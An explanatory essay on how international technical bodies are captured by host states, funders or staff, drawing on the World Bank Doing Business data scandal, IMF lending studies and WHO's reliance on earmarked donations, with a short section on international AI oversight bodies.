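# Capture of international technical bodies by host states, major funders and staff

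## What does it mean for an international body to be captured?

An international technical body is an organization that states create to do expert work for all of them, such as inspecting nuclear sites, setting standards or compiling statistics. Capture means that its decisions have come to serve one member, one donor, one industry or its own staff instead. In October 2017, for example, World Bank staff approved for printing a ranking of countries by ease of doing business that put China 85th. The Bank's leaders were negotiating with China and other members for more capital at the time. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank to review the case, report in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that staff then changed three of China's data points under pressure from the top of the Bank, and that the published report ranked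 China 78th, the same as the year before.

### The parts of an organization and what it needs from others

Most international organizations have an assembly of all member states, which typically meets once a year. A smaller board supervises the work between meetings. An executive head (a secretary-general, director-general or president) runs the secretariat, which is the permanent staff. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the assembly is the General Conference and the board is the Board of Governors. It matters a good deal who picks the executive head. Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly can appoint the Secretary-General only on the Security Council's recommendation, and the Secretary-General appoints the staff.

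None of these organs can work without things that others control. An international organization has no territory, so a state must host it under a headquarters agreement, a treaty that covers its premises, its immunities, who may enter the country to deal with it, and how disputes are settled. It has no taxpayers, so its members pay assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues set by a formula. Many also make voluntary contributions, often earmarked for purposes the donor chooses. The organization also needs staff, whom it hires directly or borrows from governments and companies that continue to pay them. Whoever supplies any of these things can threaten, openly or implicitly, to stop. The political scientist Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, calls the independence of international organizations "always provisional", because they exist among states of very unequal power.

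### Article 100

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter is meant to protect the Secretary-General and the staff from outside influence. They may not "seek or receive instructions from any government" or from any other authority outside the organization. Each member state also undertakes to respect the exclusively international character of their responsibilities and not to try to influence how they carry them out.

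The ban on instructions is older than the UN. Corell recounts that in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, Dag Hammarskjöld, the second Secretary-General, traced it to the secretariat of the League of Nations. In a passage that UNSSC's *100 years of International civil service* reprints, Hammarskjöld argued that when respect for law and truth brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of the official's neutrality.

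Governments have not always complied with the article. A United Nations study of the article in the later 1980s records that the Secretary-General complained of states arresting and detaining officials and interfering in their contracts. A panel of government experts, the Group of 18, observed that political and other pressures on the choice of staff had harmed personnel policy. The Secretary-General judged that staff had broken the rule too. He censured one official for passing colleagues an unofficial draft of a government's proposal without saying where it came from, and so becoming "an instrument of unauthorized communication between a delegation and the Secretariat". The official contested the censure before the UN's staff tribunal.

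Article 100 binds only the UN, though many other organizations have a similar clause. Its weakness is that it mainly covers instructions and attempts to influence. An official who guesses what an important member would like, and supplies it unasked, has received no instruction. Something close to this happened at the World Bank. Chinese officials lobbied hard over China's ranking, but Machen and colleagues said they were not implying improper conduct by any government. The pressure to alter the data came from inside the Bank, and the investigators thought it likely that the president's aides were trying to produce a result they believed he wanted.

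### A definition and a test

The concept of capture comes from the study of American regulators. In 1952 Samuel Huntington wrote about the influence of the railroads on the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that oversaw them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed a general theory that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives a more cautious definition, in which capture occurs when an industry deliberately turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, consistently or repeatedly.

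This needs two changes to fit an international body. First, the captor need not be an industry. International IDEA's *State Capture*, which deals with national institutions, already counts other governments and insiders among possible captors. Second, the public interest must be judged by a standard that people from many countries can accept. For a national agency, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket inferring the public interest from the statutes that the legislature has passed. The closest equivalent for an international organization is its mandate, the tasks that its members gave it in its founding treaty and later decisions.

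So capture is a lasting tilt of a body's decisions toward one member, donor, industry or staff group, against its mandate and beyond what its formal rules allow. To find out whether it has happened, one can put four questions to a decision, report or other output:

- Did it depart from the mandate?
- Did the departure serve one party's interest?
- Did that party's influence go beyond what the rules grant?
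- Would the output have been different without that party's leverage?

If all four answers are yes, the decision is a captured one. It takes a run of such decisions to make a captured body.

Much that people complain of fails this test. Members are entitled to argue. When Chinese officials protested about their ranking, the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, encouraged them to enact reforms that would raise it, the answer he said he gave every country that complained. That is ordinary influence. Nor is it capture when a large member uses the votes it has. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as Stone notes, voting rights come with quotas, which resemble shares in a company. A small member that loses a vote there may have good reason to think the system unfair, but its quarrel is with the rules. (This leaves a gap in the definition. A state strong enough to write its advantage into the founding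 treaty has no need to capture anything.)

Dependence also differs from capture. A body that gets half its money from one donor is exposed to capture by that donor, but it is not captured if its decisions never move in the donor's favour. Some bad decisions are not capture either, because they benefit no one. For the 2020 edition of the same World Bank report, a director told staff not to count three of Azerbaijan's reforms, although the team had checked and confirmed them. Machen and colleagues attributed this to his own disbelief in the reforms, and he still defended the decision when they interviewed him. It may have been an error or an abuse of his position, but there is no sign that it served any outside party.

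Suppose an inspectorate checks laboratories in forty states, and its host state pays a third of its budget in voluntary contributions. The rules require every inspection report to reach the board within thirty days. For six years, reports on the host's laboratories go to the host's ministry first, reach the board months late, and describe as minor the same faults that inspectors call serious elsewhere. Then another donor takes over the host's share of the budget, and reports on the host start to arrive on time and describe faults in the same terms as reports on other states. The answer to all four of the test's questions is yes, and six years is long enough to say that the host had captured the inspectorate.

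Suppose a standards body allocates votes in proportion to dues. The largest payer, with 30 percent of the votes, wants a standard that its own manufacturers already meet. It publishes test results, persuades enough smaller members to form a majority, and wins. This does not meet the test for capture, because the standard satisfies the body's own technical criteria and the winner used only arguments and votes. The losing states call it capture, and they are right that the outcome would have been different without the largest payer, but the same is true of any member whose vote counts.

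### Applying it to a real case

The World Bank affair is messier than either, although the evidence of what would otherwise have happened is unusually good, because it includes both the version that staff cleared for the printer and the version that the Bank published two weeks later. In between, a small group of managers looked for data points open to some "reasonable question", so that they could defend a change. One was a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about its effect, and because the law was unique to China, giving more credit for it would not change any other country's score. A senior director told the investigators that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, afterwards thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". He took her to mean that he had helped to avoid angering China during the capital talks.

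By 2021 Georgieva was head of the IMF, and in a statement that the IMF (2021) published, she said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The IMF's board kept her in office after its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly, according to *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021). Whatever her role, the ranking looks like a captured decision on all four counts. Whether that makes the Bank a captured body is much less clear, because the changes to China's data concerned one edition of one publication, which the World Bank (2021) then discontinued.

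The case also bears on a disagreement about whether capture requires intent. Carpenter and Moss hold that there is no capture unless the interest group "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation off course. They accept that this standard will miss some cases because they think false accusations are the more common mistake. By that standard, the Chinese ranking is a doubtful case of capture, since the investigators found no wrongdoing by China. Yet a member that can get a better ranking merely by being important at the right moment has an advantage that the mandate does not give it, and an international body needs protection from that too. The four questions therefore leave intent out. As a result, the assessment depends more on the question about leverage, which is usually the hardest to answer.

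Showing that someone benefited from a body's decision is not enough to show that the body was captured. Stigler advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, but Carpenter and Moss object that almost any policy leaves someone better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Accusations of capture are not much better as evidence. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) gave interest groups a single definition of capture and asked them about 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups that had taken part in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it met the definition, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that it did. A state that has just lost an argument in an international body is presumably also tempted to call the body captured.

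Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or if a new agency and policy replaced the old ones. In weak capture, the special interest takes some of the benefit, but the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and their contributors found no complete capture in the mostly American agencies they examined. A weakly captured international inspectorate is therefore worth repairing, and closing it could leave everyone worse off.

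### Devaux's legal account

The legal scholar Caroline Devaux uses a different test for capture in *Towards a legal theory of capture* (2018). She studied how businesses take part in law-making at the UN, at UNIDROIT (an institute that drafts treaties on private law) and at ICSID (a centre for settling investment disputes). These bodies need the information and support that businesses bring, and she regards such influence as a mark of democratic law-making. It becomes capture when the law-makers come to depend on keeping business satisfied and lose their freedom to act. Her test is who controls whom, regardless of how many company experts take part.

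One example in Devaux's book *La fabrique du droit du commerce international* is the Cape Town Convention of 2001, a UNIDROIT treaty that helps lenders enforce their claims on aircraft across borders. According to Cuniberti's (2019) review of the book, Boeing and Airbus formed an Aviation Working Group to work on the treaty and took part at every level of the drafting. Devaux argues that the resulting law favours creditors over debtors and states. Cuniberti largely agrees, and thinks the clearest sign of capture is that the treaty is meant to override national bankruptcy law, though he adds that the industry had only mixed success there.

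Nearly 80 ratifications suggest that many states expected to benefit from the treaty, so it is hard to be sure that UNIDROIT departed from its mandate, even if Devaux is right about who controlled the drafting. Her approach has the advantage of being usable while drafting is still under way. It fits an inspectorate less well, because inspectors could act independently in nearly everything and still go easy on one state. It also covers only economic actors, whereas many of the parties with power over international bodies are governments.

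### The exit

The exit is the end of the period in which advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The worry behind the term is that developers may build systems capable of worldwide harm before anyone has dependable ways to control them or to keep them from people who would misuse them. As long as that is so, one failure could be permanent. The world reaches the exit when the danger has passed, by whatever means. (A state that leaves an organization makes a withdrawal, which is something else.)

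Some plans would entrust all or part of this transition to an international body. A government that holds back its own developers for safety wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, and it will not take their word for it. An inspector that belongs to no single state could check. *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new bodies, finds many that follow this pattern, often with the IAEA as the model. Sam Altman of OpenAI and his co-authors want an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency that would have to approve any training run above a certain size before it starts.

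The review also lists international joint research as a model. In its fullest form, states would pool their money and talent in a body that builds advanced AI itself, in the hope that partners in one project have less reason to race each other.

The damage from capture would depend on the body's role. If an inspector favored one state, that state's developers could exceed the agreed limits while everyone else kept to them. Whoever captured a body that built the most advanced systems itself could obtain those systems and decide what they were used for.

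## How do powerful members get their way without votes, and why do the others stay?

The United States has about 16 percent of the votes at the World Bank. The board approves loans by simple majority, so the United States cannot pass or block one with its own votes. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, cite a State Department report of April 1978 on more than 500 loan votes at the international lending institutions since the start of 1977. The United States had opposed 10 of the loans and abstained on 17, and the boards approved all 27. Yet many studies have found that borrowers friendly to the United States get more loans, or loans on easier terms.

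One reason is that the boards seldom vote. At the Bank and the IMF, the chair judges the "sense of the meeting" by informally tallying the votes each speaker holds, then declares a consensus. Large shareholders therefore count for more even without a formal vote. But a member with 16 percent of the votes is still far short of a majority in that tally, so the rest of the explanation must lie outside the rules.

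### Ordinary times and emergencies

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes, committee seats and other rights set by the rules. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for instance by lobbying the executive head or shaping the agenda before a meeting. Large states have more of it because they are better informed and have easier access to decision makers, and because other states prefer to avoid disputes over issues they care little about. Structural power comes from having a good alternative to the organization, one whose use would hurt the other members. For example, a state has structural power in the IMF if it is rich enough to rescue its allies without the IMF's help. Stone thinks structural power works best when the state never has to use it openly.

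In ordinary times, formal power decides what the organization does, but a leading state takes temporary control when it has intense interests at stake. The other members accept this because a state that can always act alone cannot convincingly promise to obey rules that hurt it badly. A small state with no alternative to the organization can make that promise credibly. Stone describes the result as an unwritten bargain in which the leading state may override the rules when something vital to it is at stake, and the weaker states get a larger share of control in ordinary times than their power alone would give them.

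Both the leading state and the weaker states can leave, which limits what each can demand. Overriding the rules has to do the leading state some harm, usually through bad publicity, or it would become routine and the weaker states would be better off outside. If the harm is too great, the leading state loses interest, and the organization is worth less to the others without it. Capture requires a lasting bias, so an occasional override does not qualify. But the leading state decides for itself which interests are vital enough to justify an override, and the only check on how often it does so is the risk that the others will lose patience.

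At the IMF, powerful members can override the rules to spare a borrower. The Fund pays out its loans in instalments, and a borrower that breaks the conditions is supposed to lose the next payment. Stone (2004) argued that leading members step in to prevent this when the borrower is their client, so borrowers come to rely on their patrons more than on their reforms.

How easily a state can interfere also depends on the kind of decision the members have delegated. Executive discretion is the easiest to influence, since an agency head can settle a matter quietly and without explanation. Courts and tribunals resist better because a judge has to justify a ruling by legal reasoning that others can check, and a government caught pressuring a judge looks bad. Assemblies fall in between, because states debate openly but can still fix the agenda beforehand. By the same logic, an inspectorate that must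 publish its reasons for each finding should be harder to influence than one whose director can decide without giving reasons.

Even international courts sometimes yield slightly to powerful states. Malis and colleagues cite research on the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose dispute body sometimes avoided ruling against the United States by leaving the point undecided. The Trump administration later effectively suspended the WTO's appeals body, which is roughly what Stone's theory predicts a leading state will do when it finds its informal influence too limited.

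### A secretariat that counts votes in advance

The staff make no strategic choices in Stone's formal model, but Malis and colleagues put them at the centre in the April 2026 version of their paper. They imagine a development bank with a secretariat, one leading state that holds less than half the votes, and many ordinary members. The ordinary members are countries like Germany, which holds 4.1 percent of the World Bank's votes and contributes money without expecting loans in return. Germany's reasons for staying are therefore less obvious than a borrower's.

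Ordinary members want projects whose value for development exceeds their cost, plus any private benefit, such as orders for their own firms. The leading state, in the simplest version, cares only about a project's political value to itself and its share of the bill. The secretariat, which cares about neither development nor politics, wants approvals because they enlarge its budget and reach, and wants to avoid rejections because they waste its work and damage its reputation. If preparing a proposal takes effort worth *c* to the staff, approval brings them *b*, and rejection does further damage worth *r* to their reputation, they recommend a project only when its chance of approval is at least (*c* + *r*)/(*b* + *r*). If *c* and *r* are 1 and *b* is 3, the chance must be at least one half.

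The staff have to count votes before they write anything. If the leading state holds a share *a* of the votes and supports a proposal, the other members need to supply only ½ − *a* out of the 1 − *a* they hold. If it opposes the proposal, they must supply the full ½. When the leading state holds 16 percent of the votes, its backing cuts the support needed among the others from about 60 percent of their votes to about 40 percent. When it holds 30 percent, its backing cuts that figure from about 71 percent to about 29 percent.

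Suppose a bank's members have 100 votes in total and a project needs 50 to be approved. The leading state has 16 votes, and 84 other members have one each. The staff are considering a dam in a country the leading state likes and a port in one it dislikes. They think the port is the better project and expect 48 of the 84 to support it, against 40 for the dam. But the leading state's votes would bring the dam to 56, while the port would fall two short of approval. The staff therefore recommend the dam and shelve the port, without the leading state having to contact them.

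In Malis and colleagues' model, the secretariat sets a lower standard for projects that the leading state likes, a practice they call shading. These projects are therefore worse for development on average, even though nobody in the model wants bad projects.

Better expertise reduces the shading. Each member judges a project by averaging what everybody believed at the outset, its own information and the staff's assessment, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. With the values that Malis and colleagues use in one simulation, the staff's assessment gets 22 percent of the weight when expertise is low and 74 percent when it is high. Members who trust the same assessment tend to reach the same view. Suppose the bank's staff become able to show convincingly that the port is worth its cost and the dam is not:

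| Project | Leading state | Other members in favour | Total votes in favour | Do staff recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, low expertise | For | 40 | 56 | Yes |
| Port, low expertise | Against | 48 | 48 | No |
| Dam, high expertise | For | 10 | 26 | No |
| Port, high expertise | Against | 75 | 75 | Yes |

The leading state's 16 votes no longer decide anything, but it still pays its share. Suppose it values a project in a friendly country at 5 and one in an unfriendly country at −5, and the worthwhile projects are split equally between the two. If merit alone decides, its political gains average zero and don't cover its contribution, so it withdraws or never joins. A little more staff expertise benefits the leading state at first, because staff who can persuade the members put forward more projects, including some it favours. At the other extreme, a leading state with nearly half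 the votes gets the projects it wants regardless of merit, so the ordinary members have no reason to stay. The organization survives only if its staff are expert enough to be worth paying for, but not so expert that the leading state's support no longer matters.

On this account, Germany stays because it gets expert advice and the use of a richer member's money. Up to a point, the ordinary members gain by giving the leading state more votes, since staff who can count on that state's support will propose projects they would otherwise have held back. The founding of the IMF fits this fairly well. The United States supplied about 60 percent of the money but accepted about 30 percent of the votes. Its chief negotiator, Harry Dexter White, doubted that many countries would join a fund that one or two members could control.

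Malis and colleagues' claim that too much expertise drives the leading state away is theoretical. They offer it as an explanation for recent American withdrawals from UN bodies, but do not test it against other explanations. Their basic results hold when the leading state also cares somewhat about development, but they accept that the conflict disappears if it cares enough. A state that wanted accurate inspections for its own safety, for example, would therefore have much less reason to leave an inspectorate for having too much expertise.

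### What the lending studies measured

Favouritism is hard to isolate because a country's friendship with the United States may go together with other things that affect its loans. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, avoided this problem by studying the ten elected seats on the UN Security Council. Countries in a region often take turns holding these seats, and each must leave after two years. Winning one therefore has little to do with the state of a country's economy, but it temporarily makes the country's vote valuable. In up to 314 IMF programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008, Council members faced about two and a half fewer conditions than other borrowers, a reduction of roughly 30 percent from the average of about eight. The count does not measure how harsh each condition was. At the World Bank, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development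 Aid and International Politics*, had earlier found that Council members got more projects but not larger loans.

Dreher and his co-authors suspect that softer IMF conditions are traded for influence over the UN Security Council. Malis and colleagues repeat a case from that work, in which Zimbabwe reversed its position on the Council in 1992 after being threatened with new IMF conditions over its vote against an American-sponsored resolution on Iraq.

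Influence at the World Bank seems to work more quietly. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, studied the conditions on the Bank's loans to government budgets from 2005 to 2018. They used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure each borrower's distance from the United States, and compared each country with itself over time. Moving from the closest position to the furthest was associated with about 30 percent more conditions, covering about 60 percent more policy areas. The result for policy areas is more robust, because the effect on the number of conditions was no longer statistically significant in two checks, one that dropped loans with missing data and one that allowed for differences between years.

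A Security Council seat made no difference to these loans, which counts against the idea of a trade in votes. The officials whom Clark and Dolan interviewed could not remember anyone asking for lighter conditions, but they found it plausible that staff would speed up a loan for a preferred borrower and demand less in the process. Clark and Dolan conclude that staff give the United States what it would want without being told, perhaps to protect the Bank's funding and their own careers, which is close to shading, or perhaps because they share much of its view of the world.

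A favour can also be faster payment. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Kersting and Kilby, 2014) measured how long 5,367 World Bank investment projects took to pay out the first quarter of their money. For governments well aligned with the United States, the predicted wait fell from 32.7 months to 30.4 when a competitive election was approaching. For poorly aligned governments, it rose from 39.6 months to 41.9. These changes are modest, and Kersting and Kilby found no such pattern in new commitments or in the Bank's faster policy loans. A follow-up, *Do Domestic Politics Shape US Influence in the World Bank*, traced the effect largely to periods of divided government in Washington, possibly because a president who cannot get money for an ally through Congress has more reason to turn to the Bank.

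### The United States, or the large shareholders together?

Much of this evidence relies on General Assembly votes to identify America's friends. In *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, Copelovitch and Powers (2021) object that Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a country gives up little by voting with the United States, and its votes are a poor measure of how much it matters to the United States. They tried two other measures on IMF programmes going back to 1974: how similar two countries are in the treaties they have joined, and in the international organizations they belong to.

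When distance from the United States was measured by Assembly votes, the usual result held only weakly. A country one standard deviation further away was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a programme in a given year, and the size of programmes did not change. When distance was measured by treaties, the result reversed. More distant countries were about 6 points more likely to start a programme, and their programmes were about 60 percent larger. Shared membership of organizations made no clear difference to the likelihood or size of programmes.

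Average distance from the IMF's five traditional large shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) explained the outcomes about as well as distance from the United States. The five usually favour the same borrowers, so a loan that looks like a favour to the United States could as easily be a favour to Japan or Germany. When they disagree, the United States can lose. In 1989 British and German opposition delayed an increase in Mexico's loan that the American government strongly supported.

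The findings on loan conditions hold up best. Countries politically further from the United States got more conditions by most of the measures. Security Council members got fewer in most of the models, though they did not get more or larger programmes. Copelovitch and Powers also looked only at the IMF, so Kersting and Kilby's result on the timing of World Bank payments, for instance, still stands, although it also depends on General Assembly votes.

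The most defensible reading is that the large shareholders together soften the terms for countries they care about. Malis and colleagues support this by citing Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025), who examined 3,111 IMF board discussions and found that what the five large shareholders said tracked their own trade and aid interests. If so, some of what looks like informal American power is formal power that several states use together, which is not capture.

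### The Doing Business rankings

Statistics can reveal bias, but they rarely provide direct evidence of someone causing it. Machen and colleagues, who investigated the World Bank's Doing Business rankings, were able to read emails. They collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They found that staff altered China's data only after several other ways of raising its rank had failed.

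The day after the team cleared the report for the printer, aides to Kim, the Bank's president, asked it to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included. That would have put China 70th instead of 85th. Georgieva, the chief executive, took over a day later and ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. The next idea was to score China on the better of its two surveyed cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average, but the same rule would have raised other countries' scores too. A senior director then suggested publishing the real figures with a long explanation of China's progress. Instead, Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and a founder of the rankings, worked with the team's managers to find three data points to change, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

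China had no formal say over the ranking, but it had a part in the Bank's capital increase, and the investigators' account mentions no Chinese threat to withhold support. This looks like structural power as Stone describes it. The model of Malis and colleagues fits less well. In that model, staff choose what to recommend but always report honestly what they know, and expertise can protect the ordinary members because of that honesty. The Doing Business team had the expertise, and its managers told Kim's aides that China's data were accurate, but this did not help because people above them controlled what the members would read.

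In 2019 the Bank's staff raised Saudi Arabia's place in a ranking while the country was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the rankings measured. Jordan headed the draft list of countries that had improved most, with Saudi Arabia second, and Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it came first. The investigators thought this was probably done partly to reward Saudi Arabia.

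The people named disputed much of this. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for a wish to improve it, though he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered illegitimate changes. Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved. She had driven to a manager's home the weekend before publication to collect a printed copy, and told the investigators she could not recall why she had felt it necessary to go herself. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition and said he did not remember an email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. The investigators believed the staff, because emails supported their account and entry records placed Djankov at the Bank's offices when he claimed to have been mostly in London. Djankov blamed the Saudi change on two senior officials in the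 Middle East department, who denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place.

The staff who altered the data knew that it was wrong. They told the investigators that they could not defy the president or the chief executive without risking their jobs, and some on short contracts also feared losing the right to live in the United States. They had few written rules to point to. Djankov had also announced at a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. He left the Bank in April 2020, according to Romer's *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*. Members of the team took their concerns to management only after he left, about two and a half years after they had changed China's data.

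## What did reliance on donors do to the World Health Organization?

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives every member state one vote in its assembly, regardless of how much that state pays. Large contributors therefore have less formal power there than at the World Bank, and the Gates Foundation, an American charity that is now one of WHO's biggest funders, has no vote. But donors now set conditions on how WHO can use most of its money, so they decide much of what the organization does, though it is much harder to show that they have changed its judgement.

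### From dues to donations

In the 1970s members' dues made up about three quarters of WHO's revenue. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, trace the later decline in that share to two decisions by the members. In the early 1980s the World Health Assembly froze dues in real terms, so that they rose only with prices. In 1993 it ended the adjustment for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, a fixed sum loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Voluntary contributions had overtaken dues by the early 1990s and kept growing.

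In a dataset that Iwunna and colleagues built from WHO's financial reports, dues fell from 25 percent of the programme budget in 2010–11 to 12 percent in 2020–21. The 12 percent is a share of the $8.0 billion that WHO eventually received for 2020–21. WHO (2025) instead gives 16 percent, which is the share of the $5.8 billion that members had approved in advance. The additional money, about $2.2 billion or over a third more than planned, arrived during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of it went to emergencies and polio, and none went to the base budget, which covers WHO's main health programmes and its offices.

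How much choice WHO has in spending a voluntary contribution depends on the contribution's type. Core contributions are unconditional. Thematic contributions are for a broad subject, such as universal health coverage, and leave WHO some choice within it. WHO must spend specified contributions by a set date on a programme or project that the donor names. The table gives each type's share of all voluntary contributions, using Iwunna and colleagues' data for the first two periods and WHO's own figures for the last.

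| Type | 2010–11 | 2020–21 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 8% | 4% | 6.6% |
| Thematic | 0.5% | 7% | 6% |
| Specified | 91% | 89% | 87% |

WHO changed its funding categories during the period, so small shifts in the figures mean little. Thematic funding grew from $14 million to $480 million over the decade, but specified funding grew by more than $3.5 billion. In 2021, WHO signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions.

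A few rich donors supply most of the voluntary contributions. In 2020, high-income countries and donors based in them gave 90 percent. The United States, the Gates Foundation and Britain gave the most over the decade, although Germany was the largest donor in 2020 and 2021. Drug companies and their foundations gave under 2 percent. Even so, the $51.8 million they gave in 2016 was more than the combined voluntary contributions of all the member states in Central Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

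### Why donors earmark, and what it costs

Donors earmark because they want an organization's expertise without giving up control of their money. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, describe how the practice spread after the Cold War. Donors' aims diverged, which made it harder to agree on common spending. Parliaments and auditors wanted results they could trace to their own country's contribution, which is impossible once an organization has pooled the money. The organizations were short of funds and competing with each other, so they accepted earmarked money. Iwunna and colleagues report that Daugirdas and Burci interviewed 20 current and former WHO staff and learned that donors liked "concrete, measurable outcomes".

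Earmarking gives donors control, but each earmarked grant needs its own negotiations and reports, which leaves staff less time for the work itself. Heinzel and colleagues looked for this effect in 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four smaller development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020. The World Bank's evaluators rate the Bank's own performance on each project from 1 to 6. Projects with some earmarked money scored 0.06 lower on average than comparable projects without it, and cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise.

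Earmarked projects still performed worse after Heinzel and colleagues allowed for the possibility that donors choose pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. Donors prefer some types of loan to others, so the team used the share of earmarked projects in the same loan type and year to predict whether a project would have earmarked money. They also adjusted for how well the other projects of that type had performed.

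The fall in ratings is small, and it did not appear in the ratings of what the projects achieved. Only two of the five lenders, the World Bank and the African Development Bank, showed a statistically significant effect. The result on supervision costs is more persuasive, though it comes from the World Bank alone. None of the five lenders is a health agency, but WHO probably bears a similar burden, since it has had 1,300 agreements to manage in a year. This burden is a form of waste that harms every member, rather than a form of capture.

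### The Gates Foundation's grants

The Gates Foundation provided 9.5 percent of WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023. *Who's leading WHO?* (2025) sorted all the grants to WHO recorded on the foundation's website by disease, health issue and activity. BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio* summarizes the results. Between 2000 and 2024 the foundation made 640 grants to WHO, worth $5.5 billion. Almost 60 percent of the money, $3.2 billion, was for polio. More than 80 percent was for infectious diseases, including polio, and more than half was for vaccine programmes and related projects, which overlap with both categories.

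Other subjects got little. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports $297 million for mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria, and $240 million for sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV. Strengthening health systems got $37 million, and water and sanitation got $12 million. Less than 1 percent went to non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, which cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide. An earlier poster by Kennedy and Thakrar found nearly the same proportions in 535 grants up to 2022, all of them earmarked.

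According to the study, it does no harm for the foundation to pay for polio if somebody else pays for health systems. The trouble comes when no large donor cares about a subject and dues are too small to make up for it, which leaves what the study calls a "pocket of poverty" in the budget. The study puts most of the blame on the member states for failing to raise dues over four decades.

The foundation replied that governments should be the main funders of WHO, and that it hoped its own share would shrink. WHO replied that work on one disease can build capacity that helps with others.

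### Capture, or filling a gap?

A lopsided set of grants does not by itself show that other programmes lost out. A health agency might divide $100 million of dues equally among four programmes, and a foundation might then give $60 million to one of them. That programme would have $85 million of the agency's $160 million, or 53 percent, but the other three would still have $25 million each. They would lose only if the gift had side effects. If managing it took up staff who cost $9 million and used to work on the other three programmes, each would lose $3 million of staff time. They would lose more if members responded to the outside money by letting their dues shrink.

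Much of the evidence on WHO suggests that the foundation was filling a funding gap. Members froze their dues in the 1980s and 1990s, before the foundation existed, so its grants cannot have caused the freeze. In the development organizations that Heinzel and colleagues describe, earmarked money mostly came on top of core funds, which stayed roughly stable. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* found that over 97 percent of the foundation's global health spending went to infectious diseases, so its grants to WHO mainly reflect its own priorities. When the American withdrawal helped to leave the international polio programme $2.3 billion short, the foundation pledged $1.2 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Leaders Pledge $1.9 Billion to Polio Eradication*.

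Donors' money may have made it easier for members to keep the freeze going, even if it did not start it. Staff spend more and more of their time cultivating donors. In 2017 the assembly noted "with great concern" how far WHO relied on polio money, because running down the polio programme would endanger assets that the rest of the organization needed. By 2022–23 the foundation was supplying 56.5 percent of WHO's funds for polio eradication, so if WHO's experts concluded that the last stretch of eradication was not worth the cost, they would have to tell the programme's main donor.

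The grants show dependence, which could lead to capture, but they do not show that capture has happened. Polio eradication is within WHO's mandate, and the members approve a budget with a separate segment for it. WHO's constitution allows voluntary contributions, so the foundation is also acting within the rules. Better evidence of capture would be WHO moving its own flexible money toward the foundation's interests, or softening scientific advice that the foundation disliked. Iwunna and colleagues counted what WHO received, and *Who's leading WHO?* counted what the foundation gave. Neither examined how WHO's staff reached their decisions, and Iwunna and colleagues say that hardly any published studies include interviews with donors and officials.

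The case against the members is stronger, because they set the dues and the richer ones earmark most of what they give beyond that. In a statement to WHO's budget committee, EEAS's *PBAC44*, the European Union acknowledged that members are partly responsible for the balance between earmarked and flexible funding. The statement also supports "full cost recovery", which would require earmarked grants to cover their own administrative costs.

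### Donors without names

WHO has also tried to depend less on its main donors by finding new ones. In 2020 it gained a fundraising partner, the WHO Foundation. The foundation is a legally separate charity that can approach companies and wealthy individuals whose money WHO may not take directly. At its launch, the founders promised money for all of WHO's work, given as flexibly as possible.

Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025), in *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, checked this against the donations the charity disclosed up to the end of 2023. It had received $82.8 million, a small sum compared with WHO's budget. The largest share, just under $40 million, was for the charity's own running costs. Anonymous donors gave 62 percent of the total, and their share rose from 34 percent in the first period to 87 percent in 2023. The charity's chief executive said they feared being pestered for more money.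 WHO, by contrast, publishes the name of every direct donor, with the amount and purpose of the donation.

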